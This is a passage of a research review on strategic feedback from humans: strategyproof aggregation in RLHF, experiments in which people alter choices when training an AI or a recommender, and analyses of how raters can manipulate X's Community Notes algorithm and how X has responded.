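However, the result depends on labellers making no errors. The labeller who exaggerated her slight preference for style A could still gain influence, because her honest answers would often have favoured style B. Wojtowicz and colleagues give a limit on how far ordinary RLHF can depart from the strategyproof rule when labellers make errors.

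The lottery can also provide much less benefit than the best policy, because it ignores how strongly people feel. If most people slightly prefer one response and a few would suffer greatly from it, the lottery usually gives that response. To see how often this matters, Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated preferences from real choices about kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems and chatbot responses (the last from 2,387 people). In all four cases, the lottery achieved most of the benefit of the best policy. On kidneys and food, people's preferences mostly pointed in the same direction and differed only in strength. On chatbot responses, their preferences often pointed in different directions too, and some people would have been better off with a chatbot that chose at random. The researchers assumed the recorded choices were honest, so they measured how much benefit the lottery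 loses but did not test whether it makes people more truthful.

### Payments, weights and filters

Charging people can make them take account of the harm their lies do to others. Suppose Mia would pay $0.50 for a chatbot to use style A, and Tom would pay $1 for style B. Under a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) scheme, the developer picks the style with the higher total reported value and charges each person for the loss their report causes the other. If both are honest, B wins and Tom pays $0.50. If Mia claims that A is worth $3 to her, A wins, but she pays $1 for a style worth only $0.50 to her.

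*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes work that applies this idea to fine-tuning, along with older schemes that pay for honest opinions when nobody can check the answers. In one of these, the Bayesian truth serum, people give their own answer and predict how others will answer. They earn a reward if their answer is more common than people predicted. A simpler scheme pays labellers for agreeing with one another, but this risks rewarding conformity.

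Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. VCG also measures preferences by willingness to pay, so a rich labeller can count for more than a poor one who cares just as much. A labeller who wants to promote a political cause may willingly give up a small bonus for honesty.

Labellers can be rewarded with influence instead of money. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, adjust each labeller's weight over time so that truthful feedback is in her interest. They find that total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, under simple averaging, but in proportion to √T under their method. With their method, 100 times as many rounds therefore produce about 10 times the loss. They support this with simulations. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that the method assumes labellers want to influence the estimated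 preferences, when most labellers probably care about what the model ends up doing.

The method also aims to identify the most accurate labeller, which makes sense for questions with a right answer but is harder to justify for questions of taste. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, face a similar difficulty when filtering out careless users. They show users responses from a stronger and a weaker model, and treat users as more attentive the more often they favour the stronger one. Someone who sincerely likes the weaker model's style would look careless. If users knew about the filter, they would have a reason to choose what they thought the majority liked.

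Developers can also limit the damage from false labels without considering why people give them. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) assumes that an adversary sees each honest label and can reverse up to a fixed number of them. This assumption suits a large group with a few saboteurs. But if one labeller in five is strategic, up to a fifth of the labels may be false, and if everyone exaggerates a little, a small limit on the number of false labels would be unrealistic.

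### What the guarantees assume

The guarantees for RLHF mostly assume that a labeller's reward is a weighted sum of fixed features. Wojtowicz and colleagues say that their guarantees apply exactly if the developer freezes the model's internal representation and trains only a final linear layer. More complicated preferences can be included by adding features. For example, someone who likes humour only in casual answers needs a feature for humour and casualness combined. But the pessimistic median requires independent features, and this one depends on the other two, because a model that is always funny and always casual must also have the combination.

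The median can fail badly without that independence. Suppose that accuracy and friendliness compete, and the model balances them in proportion to their median weights. Three labellers have weights of (1, 1), (3, 3) and (4, 8) for accuracy and friendliness. Both medians are 3, so the model gives them equal emphasis. The third labeller wants twice as much emphasis on friendliness as on accuracy. If she understates how much she cares about accuracy and reports (1.5, 8), the medians become 1.5 and 3, and she gets exactly the balance she wants.

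These rules also require a way to ensure that each labeller has only one account. In the five-labeller example, the person at 0.9 could open two extra accounts and move the median from 0.5 to 0.6. With four extra accounts, she would move it to 0.9. This is a serious problem for a public chatbot that collects ratings from anyone with an email address, but less so for a company that employs its labellers.

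Strategyproofness protects against one person acting alone, but groups can still trade votes. Suppose Ana gains 5 from humour and loses 1 from emojis, Ben gains 5 from emojis and loses 1 from humour, and Carl loses 1 from each. Majority voting rejects both. If Ana and Ben agree to support both, each gains 4 instead of 0. The developer then has false data about what Ana and Ben like, although in this case the three people are better off in total because the trade reflects how strongly they feel.

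Even a sound rule has no effect on labellers who do not understand or believe it. Someone who suspects that the company really takes an average will still exaggerate. Kleine Buening and colleagues offer proofs without experiments, and the tests in the Fickinger papers and in Hao and Duan use simulated people. Simulations can miss successful lies. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe auction rules that developers train by having a program search for profitable lies and penalising the rule for any it finds. Some of these rules looked almost strategyproof until a stronger search found lies the original program had missed. Real labellers might find others, especially if they can share what they learn and try again after each new version of the model.

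## Do people act differently when they know a machine is learning from them?

In several experiments, people changed their behaviour when they knew a machine was learning from them. Designers of strategyproof rules expect people to influence what a learner learns whenever they benefit from it, and those who rely on people to teach the learner expect them to make an extra effort to help it. In the experiments, though, the changes often earned people nothing, and it is hard to say whether the new behaviour reflected what they wanted better or worse than the old.

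### Turning down money to teach fairness

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of $10. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed, and if she rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer, but many people reject offers below about $3.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, had 213 people respond to 24 offers between $1 and $6. They told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and put a webcam icon on the screen as a reminder. They did not mention training to the other 103. The participants who were told about the training rejected more of the offers of $3 or less than the other group did. The published test statistics imply a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations. The two groups responded similarly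 to higher offers.

Rejecting an offer cost little because the bonus was only 5% of a participant's earnings from one randomly chosen round. Someone who rejected all twelve low offers gave up about 5 cents on average. The later session paid 15%. The training would pay for itself if it raised the AI's average offer by 33 cents, so the trainers could have been rejecting offers to increase their own later earnings.

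A second experiment, with about 335 people, tested this by telling some trainers that only other participants would face the AI. These trainers accepted fewer low offers than people who were not training anything, a difference of about 0.69 standard deviations. The difference was about 0.62 for people training an AI they would face themselves, and the two training groups did not differ significantly. Treiman and colleagues suggest that people may have trained the AI for others hoping that others would do the same for them. But TRIADS, the Washington University institute that funded the work, reports very similar results when participants believed that nobody in the study would meet the AI.

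Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) report the same shift across five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. They later invited participants to play again and told them that their choices would no longer train anything. Those who had trained the AI before kept behaving as they had during training, which the researchers interpret as habit. If so, a developer cannot restore people's ordinary behaviour just by switching the learner off.

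### What a learner would infer from a rejection

Suppose a responder dislikes the unfairness of a $2 offer as much as she would dislike losing $1.50. Accepting is then worth $0.50 to her, and under the Boltzmann rule with λ = 1 she accepts 62% of the time. Now suppose she knows that an AI will learn from her choice, and that rejecting the offer to teach the AI to offer more is worth $1 to her. Rejecting is then worth $0.50 more than accepting, so she accepts only 38% of the time.

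A learner that assumes she is choosing sincerely ignores the extra dollar and infers that the unfairness bothers her as much as losing $2.50. If it later plays on her behalf in a game where nobody is learning, it will turn down every $2 offer and leave her $0.50 worse off each time.

This calculation assumes that ordinary play shows what she really wants, which is debatable. In an ordinary round, she is deciding whether to take a few cents. When her answer will train an AI that makes offers to other people, she is closer to someone voting on a rule, and she may ask herself for the first time what people ought to be offered. On this reading, her answers in the training condition show her considered values, while ordinary play shows what she does when she isn't thinking about them. A developer building an AI to make offers to the public would then have good reason to prefer data from the training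 condition.

The results for people who trained the AI for others fit this reading. So does the persistence, because someone who had worked out what she believed would probably keep acting on it, but habit explains the persistence equally well.

*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) examines how much thought goes into these choices. In its three experiments, the AI would learn to respond to offers instead of making them, and some participants would later make offers to it. If they taught it to accept $2, they could keep $8. Accepting low offers could therefore earn them money both immediately and in the later session, but participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on deliberation.

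Kool had already suggested in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* that the earlier experiment may just have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers, and that they "could just be taking the easy way out".

The 2025 results make it unlikely that participants were planning to earn more money. They are weaker evidence that participants weren't thinking, because someone could deliberate carefully and still want an AI that refuses insulting offers. The 2024 study did not ask participants about their motives, so it cannot settle the question either.

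One could instead ask people which of their choices an AI should learn from. *Should I State or Should I Show?*, a 2026 experiment, partly does this. People choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, knowing that their choices will be used to set up an AI agent that makes similar choices for them. They also write instructions for the agent and decide which type of information to give it. Someone who prefers to give it instructions rather than a record of her choices may think her choices are a poor guide to what she wants.

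### When fairness costs the teacher more

People were less willing to train an algorithm for other people's benefit in an experiment by Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*. Each of 161 people made 30 choices between two ways of dividing money with a partner. An algorithm trained on those choices then made one more division, which also counted for payment. The groups differed in whom the algorithm's decisions would affect:

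| Who would bear the consequences | Selfish choices |
|---|---|
| the current pair | 70.3% |
| the current pair and a future pair | 71.1% |
| the same, and the chooser also earns half of what the future chooser gets | 73.0% |
| the same, but with a 50% chance of earning half of the future partner's payoff instead | 58.7% |
| the current pair, with a 50% chance that the algorithm's payoffs are swapped | 63.9% |

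Knowing that the algorithm would also decide for a future pair made no detectable difference. But the first two groups had only 34 people each, so the study could have missed a fall in selfish choices of up to about 7 percentage points. Behaviour changed most clearly when choosers had a stake in the future pair and might end up with the partner's share. The risk of a swap within the current pair had a smaller effect, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

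Everyone in this study was training an algorithm, so the study cannot show how people would have chosen without one. It does suggest that people's willingness to teach fairness for strangers' sake depends on the task. Teaching fairness in the ultimatum game means rejecting a poor offer, which many people want to do anyway, whereas in the game that Klockmann and colleagues used, it means giving up your own money when nobody has treated you badly. Perhaps the presence of a learner mostly strengthens inclinations that people already have, in which case a developer could not correct for it with the same adjustment in every task.

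### Likes, skips and listening time

People have a more practical reason to shape what a recommender system learns, because they will receive its suggestions. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it in two five-minute sessions. The researchers told each group something different, but the player always chose songs at random, so any systematic difference between the groups came from what they had been told.

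Before the second session, some participants learned that the algorithm would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and others that it would pay more attention to listening time. The first group used the like and dislike buttons on an average of 11.7 songs, about 1.8 times the second group's 6.4 (the paper's abstract gives 1.9). People who were told neither were roughly midway between the two.

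A learner that ignored these beliefs would infer that the first group had much stronger opinions about music. It would also misinterpret missing ratings. Someone who leaves a song unrated probably has no strong feelings about it if she thinks that likes matter, but if she thinks that only listening time matters, she may love the song and see no point in rating it.

Cen and colleagues also told half the participants that they would get personalised recommendations at the end, and told the other half that the study was about the general population's taste. Those expecting recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds and made 6.9 more clicks on other controls. They also spent nearly a fifth less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to show the algorithm more of their taste.

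But if people responded to information about the algorithm only because they wanted better recommendations, the information should have affected those who expected recommendations most, and there was no strong evidence that it did. Part of the response may therefore have been habit, or an attempt to do what the researchers seemed to want. Cen and colleagues argue that trying to please the researchers doesn't fully explain the response, because people who were told about listening time cut back on likes, which their instructions hadn't mentioned. That is not very convincing, since anyone told to focus on listening time might stop using the buttons. Their better evidence is that expecting recommendations increased clicks on controls that no instructions had mentioned.

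Someone who presses "like" more often may still mean it every time. The survey after the experiment gives clearer examples of misleading feedback. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to get more punk. Others withheld likes from songs they enjoyed to keep similar ones from filling their feeds. The first habit would lead a learner to overestimate how much someone likes a song, and the second to underestimate it. These errors could partly cancel out across a whole platform and still leave the learner with a wrong picture of each person.

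About 47% of participants described clearly strategic behaviour on platforms they use, 28% described none, and the rest gave unclear answers. These shares are rough because the question gave examples of strategic behaviour, which may have prompted people to agree, and because ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten separate sessions. People may also steer a platform for other people's benefit. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes research on TikTok users who followed accounts and shared videos partly to influence other people's feeds and resist the suppression of marginalised identities.

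### Steering an algorithm against one's own impulses

A person may also avoid something she likes because she knows she will spend too long on it. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models a user who decides deliberately whether to open an item but then stays on it impulsively. The algorithm optimises for the time she spends.

Suppose a user spends an average of 10 minutes on a celebrity clip and 4 on a language lesson, which she values more. If she opens whatever she sees, an algorithm that maximizes viewing time will show her clips. To be shown lessons instead, she has to open fewer than 40% of the clips, because 40% of 10 minutes is 4 minutes. Each time she skips a clip, she misses something she would have enjoyed a little.

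Whether that is worthwhile depends on how far ahead she looks. Suppose, for simplicity, that each clip is worth 1 to her and each lesson 1.5, and that she must refuse five clips before the algorithm switches to lessons. She loses 5 by refusing the clips and then gets 0.5 more from each lesson than she would from a clip, so she needs ten lessons to break even. If she looks fewer than 15 recommendations ahead, she does better to keep watching clips. If she could instead watch the five clips and press a "not interested" button each time, losing 0.2 per press, she would break even after two lessons, or seven recommendations in all.

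Shirali proves that the full model has such a threshold. Users who look far enough ahead can steer the algorithm, while the others end up serving its objective. A small signal that takes some effort, such as an extra click, can considerably reduce how far ahead users need to look.

In this model, the strategic refusals reveal what the user wants while the ten minutes of unplanned viewing mislead the algorithm, so a developer who filtered out the refusals as tactics would discard the best evidence. But the model assumes that the algorithm correctly works out users' strategies, and it does not establish how many real users plan far enough ahead.

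### When the machine has already decided

People can also behave differently around a machine they cannot influence. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports four studies, with 1,305 people, based on Newcomb's paradox. Participants could take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A contained $1. Participants learned that an AI had predicted their choice, and that Box B contained $3 if it had predicted they would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. The contents were already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only Box B.

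In the first study, 41% of people gave up the guaranteed dollar with an AI, compared with 26% when a random wheel determined the contents. In the second, 42–45% gave it up with an AI and 15% with a random process. Across the two studies combined, the odds of giving up the dollar were 3.39 times as high with the AI. A learner that treated these choices as direct evidence of preferences would infer that more than 40% of people did not want the dollar.

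Naito and Shirado's explanation is that some people treat their own choice as evidence of what the AI has predicted. Someone who reasons this way expects to find $3 in Box B if she takes it alone. But participants in the second study thought, on average, that the AI was about 62% accurate. At that accuracy, by this reasoning, Box B alone would be worth $1.86 and both boxes would be worth $2.14. Taking one box is the better choice only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. Some participants may have believed that it was, but those who took one box and those who took both had similar beliefs about its accuracy, so something else must have contributed.

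The effect also appeared when the predictor was a human expert. In hypothetical scenarios about job interviews, phone coupons and the like, 27% of choices followed the one-box pattern when an AI had made a prediction, 37% when a human expert had, and 11% when nobody had. The effect also persisted with experience. In the last study, some people faced an AI that always predicted they would take both boxes. After four rounds of feedback, 31% still took only Box B in the fifth round and got nothing.

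These participants were not strategic in the sense used here, because they could not affect what the AI had predicted. Their behaviour shows that comparing people who know about an AI with people who don't can overstate how strategically people act, since some of the difference may be a reaction to the AI itself.

### A field test

Nobody in these experiments had much at stake. A rejected offer of $3 cost at most 15 cents, and the boxes held no more than $4. Treiman and colleagues note that people accept more unfair offers when more money is involved, so people might stop giving up money to teach the machine if the stakes were serious. But someone who will use the same music service for years has more reason to train it than a participant in a short study.

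The experimenters also told people about the learner, and in the ultimatum game they reminded them in every round. Users of real platforms mostly have to guess what the algorithm tracks and may forget about it, so the effect may be weaker there. But the experiments could also understate the effect, because people in a control group may bring habits from Spotify or TikTok.

Field data are scarce. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. The recommender learned from the behaviour the campaign produced, and people's engagement remained different after the campaign ended. The study did not test whether users were trying to influence the recommender, but it shows that a field test of this question has to stop the recommender from adapting during the test. Otherwise,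 differences in what people see will be mixed up with differences in how they respond.

A music service could run such a test without deceiving anybody. Each consenting subscriber would have one month in which their activity shaped their later recommendations and one in which it did not, in random order. A notice at the start of each month would tell them which it was. Another group would get no notice. In both months, the service would freeze its recommender and draw one song in ten at random from a common pool.

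The main comparison would be between how the groups treated the random songs in the first month, since people who trained the system then may keep their habits in the second. In Cen and colleagues' experiment, expecting recommendations changed people's use of likes and dislikes by about 0.4 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect one-tenth as large, the service would need about 10,000 people in each group. The group without a notice would show which of the other two conditions everyday behaviour resembles.

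The service could then test whether any difference was a distortion by building two feeds for each subscriber who agreed, one from each month's record. Subscribers would use both feeds for several weeks without knowing which was which, then say which they wanted to keep. Listening time would be a poor measure of success because it may reflect the impulses people were trying to overcome. If most people preferred the feed built from the month that did not count, behaving strategically had hidden what they wanted. If they preferred the other feed, their strategic behaviour had made the data more useful, and the developer should keep it. If people behaved the same way in both months, a sincere-choice model would be good enough for that service.

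The service could also ask subscribers, as *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) did in a survey, whether they have ever interacted with an item, or avoided one, to change their own recommendations. The answers would show whether the people who say they do this are the ones whose behaviour changes. But a subscriber's activity mainly affects her own feed, so the result might not hold for raters whose answers help decide what everybody sees.

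## What strategic raters do to a deployed preference model: Community Notes

In the Community Notes programme on the social network X, volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X displays a note if enough raters with different points of view find it helpful. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) counts 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes up to January 2025, and about 8% of the notes were on display. Meta, TikTok and Google have adopted similar systems. According to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*, AI wrote half of the notes displayed in the first three weeks of May 2026, but people still rate the notes.

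Community Notes raters often care whether a note is shown. A rater may think a note is accurate but still want it hidden because it embarrasses a politician she supports. X publishes the code and the ratings, so researchers can rerun the system with strategic ratings added and measure the damage.

### Separating quality from viewpoint

The programme used majority rule when it began in 2021 under the name Birdwatch. In March 2022 it switched to a "bridging" algorithm, which looks for agreement between people who usually disagree, and announced the change to raters in a banner. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) examines how ratings changed and finds that polarization decreased.

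The algorithm scores "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and explains every rating with one formula:

rating = μ + rater leniency + note quality + rater viewpoint × note viewpoint

Here μ is a constant for the whole system, and leniency is a rater's general tendency to call notes helpful. The software estimates all these numbers together from the ratings. X displays a note only if its estimated quality is at least 0.40, its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks.

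Suppose two notes each get 80 ratings, 60 from raters with a viewpoint of −0.5 and 20 from raters with a viewpoint of 0.5. For every rater, μ and leniency add up to 0.25.

| | "Helpful" from raters at −0.5 | "Helpful" from raters at 0.5 | Overall | Note viewpoint | Note quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backed by one side | 60 of 60 | 0 of 20 | 75% | −1 | 0.25 |
| Backed by both | 45 of 60 | 15 of 20 | 75% | 0 | 0.50 |

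Majority rule would treat the two notes the same. The formula attributes much of the first note's support to shared viewpoint, so its estimated quality is well below 0.40. The second note has equal support on both sides, so the formula attributes none of that support to viewpoint.

The last term functions as an ideal point model. A rater's viewpoint corresponds to x in the model of roll call voting, and a note's viewpoint corresponds to β. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) describes the term as a one-dimensional spatial voting model. Political scientists mostly want to know x, but Community Notes estimates x to remove its influence and then acts on what remains.

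This gives the system some protection against strategic rating. If a rater marks down every note that hurts her party, whatever she thinks of it, the software estimates a more extreme viewpoint for her and attributes most of her opposition to that. But the formula has no term for wanting a particular note displayed or hidden. When a rater departs from her usual pattern for tactical reasons, the software may treat the departure as evidence about the note's quality.

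The real system also penalises large estimates, so a note needs enough ratings as well as good ones. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) calculates that the penalty on quality has the same effect as adding about nine ratings that show no quality. With the penalties included, the second note's quality falls from 0.50 to about 0.44, which is still above the threshold. With only 16 ratings in the same proportions, it would be about 0.30.

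An honest supporter can therefore harm a note. Suppose a note has 40 ratings and an estimated quality of 0.400. A lenient rater, whose predicted rating for a note of no particular quality is 0.70, rates it helpful. Her rating is only 0.30 above that prediction, so it pulls the estimate down to 0.398. She would have done better not to rate the note, so the procedure is not strategyproof.

### When 12% of raters mark down good notes

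*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated notes and raters because nobody knows the true quality of real notes or the motives of the people who rate them. The simulation has 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, spread as unevenly as the real ones. The researchers ran X's algorithm on these ratings and compared the notes it selected with the notes that deserved selection.

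Honest raters in the simulation followed the formula, with some noise. Bad raters rated poor notes the same way, but when a note was good enough to publish, they swapped their probabilities of rating it helpful and unhelpful. Once about 12% of raters did this consistently, the system published none of the helpful notes, and all the notes it did publish were unhelpful.

The algorithm tries to filter out such raters by removing anyone whose ratings match the eventual verdicts less than two-thirds of the time. This works well while bad raters are fairly rare. But the verdicts are themselves based on the ratings, so once bad raters reach about 12%, they change enough verdicts that their own ratings start to match, and the filter keeps them.

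Bad raters who targeted only notes with one viewpoint had to make up about 20% of all raters to cut the share of those notes that were published from around 20% to around 1%. Other notes were largely unaffected. If honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, bad raters could suppress nearly all the helpful notes they targeted with as little as 5% of the total.

Truong and colleagues' data from X covered 1.15 million raters, so 12% would be about 138,000 people. A smaller group could supply the same share of ratings if its members rated unusually often, but it would still have to act consistently across the whole system. The simulated bad raters also knew each note's true quality, which real ones would have to guess.

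Even with no bad raters, the system failed to publish 30–40% of helpful notes, and a similar share of the notes it published were unhelpful. Most of these unhelpful notes must have fallen just short of helpful, because published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the notes that should have been published. In a smaller simulation where everyone rated every note, the two error rates were 1.3% and 7%. Much of the error without bad raters therefore seems to come from sparse data. More ratings would reduce it, but they would not help if 12% of them came from people marking down good notes.

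### Why a few ratings can be enough

Changing the status of a single note takes far fewer people. Selvam and colleagues, four of whom work on Community Notes, looked at recent notes with at least ten ratings and a quality estimate below the median of 0.24. They calculated that fewer than ten additional ratings could push up to 10.7% of these notes over the 0.40 threshold. The figure was 1% for the bottom quarter and zero for notes with estimates below −0.05.

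The cause is that the software infers a rater's viewpoint from her past ratings, and she chooses what to rate and how. People who agree with one another can therefore appear to disagree, and the formula would treat their joint support as agreement across the political divide. Raters have an incentive to fake a viewpoint because their apparent viewpoint affects how much their ratings count.

Selvam and colleagues worked on a copy of the data and did not change any live notes. Their figure applies to the core formula, without the other safeguards X runs alongside it. The figure also leaves out what happens after a note appears, when new raters see it and may vote it back down.

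Hiding a good note may be easier than promoting a bad one. Laprevotte simulated both with a reconstruction of the core formula. One rating from an established account was enough to bring 24.4% of published notes below the threshold, and five were enough for 66.4%. Five such ratings could promote only 4.0% of the notes still waiting. The difference makes sense because many published notes are only just above the threshold. In the reconstruction, the median quality of the notes X had published was 0.416.

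### The repairs X has made

Most ways of making manipulation harder also have drawbacks. Selvam and colleagues note that stricter identity checks would exclude some legitimate contributors, and that a higher threshold would delay good notes. Published notes already take an average of 26 hours to appear, according to research cited by Truong and colleagues.

X chose a fix that avoids much of this drawback. X invites some contributors to rate particular notes and recalculates each note's quality from the invited ratings alone. If the result differs too much from the estimate based on all ratings, X does not display the note. Contributors can still rate whatever they like, but a group that wants to promote a note also needs enough of its members to be invited to rate it. If X invited one contributor in a hundred, the group would need about 100 times as many accounts. The fix limits the influence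 raters gain by choosing which notes to rate, but they can still choose how to rate them.

As further safeguards, X rescores notes without the most active 0.1% of raters and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale. It also looks for raters whose ratings are suspiciously similar. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, X said such ratings no longer help a note reach helpful status. But people who sincerely agree also rate alike, so X faces the same difficulty as political scientists who try to distinguish party discipline from shared belief.

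An older fix gives some raters more weight. *Contributor scores*, a guide to Community Notes, says the extra weight goes to people who are good at identifying which notes both sides will find helpful. Normally, only ratings made before a note's first verdict count towards the score, so raters can't earn credit by copying the verdict. But the score still rewards predicting what others will think, so a rater who spots an error she expects everyone else to miss can protect her score by rating the note helpful.

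The check against invited ratings, the rescoring without very active raters and the minimum from each side can all keep a bad note off the site, but none of them can restore a good note that a group has voted down.

Laprevotte proposes a rule that would make notes harder to suppress. It would publish a note if the evidence for it was at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence for five notes that X had already published, and if the note met some further conditions. Used alongside the core formula, the rule cuts the share of published notes that one established account could suppress from 24.4% to 5.6%. But it also raises the share of waiting notes that five accounts could promote from 4.0% to 17.7%. Laprevotte offers a stricter version that makes this increase smaller, but it publishes fewer additional notes and publishes them later.

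### Giving more influence to raters who track quality

Goyal and colleagues change the formula itself by giving each rater an estimated sensitivity to quality:

rating = μ + rater leniency + sensitivity × note quality + rater viewpoint × note viewpoint

The standard formula sets everyone's sensitivity to 1. The new formula gives a rater a high sensitivity if her ratings rise and fall with note quality, after adjusting for her leniency and viewpoint. It gives a low sensitivity to someone who rates at random or always backs her own side.

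Suppose ten people rate a note. After the software subtracts the other terms, eight of their ratings stand at 0.5 and two at −0.4. If all ten count equally, the note's quality is 0.32 and X does not display it. If the two critics have a sensitivity of 0.5, the estimate rises to 0.42, which is enough. (Both figures ignore the penalties.)

As in Congress, a good fit to the standard formula is not a sign of sincerity. Goyal and colleagues found that trusting the raters whose behaviour the formula predicts best would give the most weight to extreme partisans, because someone who always supports her own side is very predictable.

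They tested their model on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. Sensitivity appears to be a stable trait, at least in active raters. They split each person's ratings into random halves and estimated sensitivity from each half. The two estimates correlated at 0.89 among people with at least 500 ratings, but at only 0.33 among people with 20 to 50.

The new model needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the standard model's accuracy on heavily rated notes. But Goyal and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing each model's early estimates with its own later ones, so a model whose estimates settled quickly on a wrong value would also score well. They therefore ran a simulation in which they knew the true quality of every note. When 30% of the simulated raters were bad, the new model's squared error was about a quarter lower than the standard model's.

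The bad raters in that simulation voted by ideology, at random or always the same way. Strategic raters are harder to catch because they can rate normally until a note matters to them. In another test, Goyal and colleagues added coordinated "not helpful" ratings to the real data. These came from groups of 10 to 80 established raters, who had already earned influence through ordinary ratings and now targeted good notes from the other side. The new model reduced the damage to the notes' estimated quality by 8–39%, but that measure squares each change, so the typical change was only about 4–22% smaller.

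Goyal and colleagues do not claim that their model is strategyproof. They acknowledge that someone could rate honestly to build up influence and then use it on a few targets, and that a large enough group could shift the quality estimates the model uses to evaluate every rater. The model should help most against careless and habitually partisan raters, who may well be more common than raters who patiently plan manipulation.

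### Manipulation of the real system

Reports of actual manipulation are few and mostly concern attempts to hide notes. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes five accounts that worked together during the 2024 UK election. They voted down 97% of the corrective notes on 84 tweets from Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and others linked to the Conservative Party. An unusually high proportion of the notes on those tweets lost their helpful status. Indicator could not establish who ran the accounts, and says some of their objections to the notes were right.

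Columbia Journalism Review's *Get Noted* (2025) reports that a Telegram channel asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to rate a note on one of the channel's own X posts as unhelpful. The note had gained helpful status and lost it about 24 hours later. The reporters found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another, but do not say what happened to the other notes. *Block Community Notes We Don't Like* (2024), in the conservative outlet The Federalist, accuses supporters of Kamala Harris of trying to manipulate notes through a Discord server, but calls their attempts largely ineffective.

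Notes often disappear without any known campaign. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 43,782 displayed notes and found that 30.2% later lost their helpful status. A single disappearance after an appeal on Telegram is therefore weak evidence that the appeal worked. Notes on political posts and on posts by people with many followers were especially likely to disappear, so it would be fairest to compare the notes on Sunak's tweets with notes on other prominent politicians' tweets.

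Chuai and colleagues also studied the four hours before and after each note appeared. After display, raters who had usually agreed with the note's writer became more favourable, and those who had usually disagreed became more negative. The second group supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in that period. When the researchers removed its later ratings and reran the algorithm, the estimated quality of the notes that had disappeared rose substantially.

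Chuai and colleagues think ideological or strategic rating explains the disappearances better than poor note quality does. Their evidence is limited, because removing a note's critics will usually raise its score even if the critics were sincere. Some notes would also disappear if every rater were honest. X displays a note when its score first crosses the threshold, which can happen after a chance run of favourable ratings, and later ratings can bring the score back down. Chuai and colleagues accept that their data cannot separate individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordination.

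The real system shows no sign of having broken down as the simulated one did. Laprevotte used ratings from people to whom X had shown notes at random, so they had not sought out the notes they rated. Of their "helpful" and "not helpful" ratings of notes that X published between November 2025 and August 2026, 90.8% were "helpful". That figure should be much lower if most published notes were bad. But it does not measure how often strategic raters kept good notes from being published, which is what most of the reported campaigns were trying to do.
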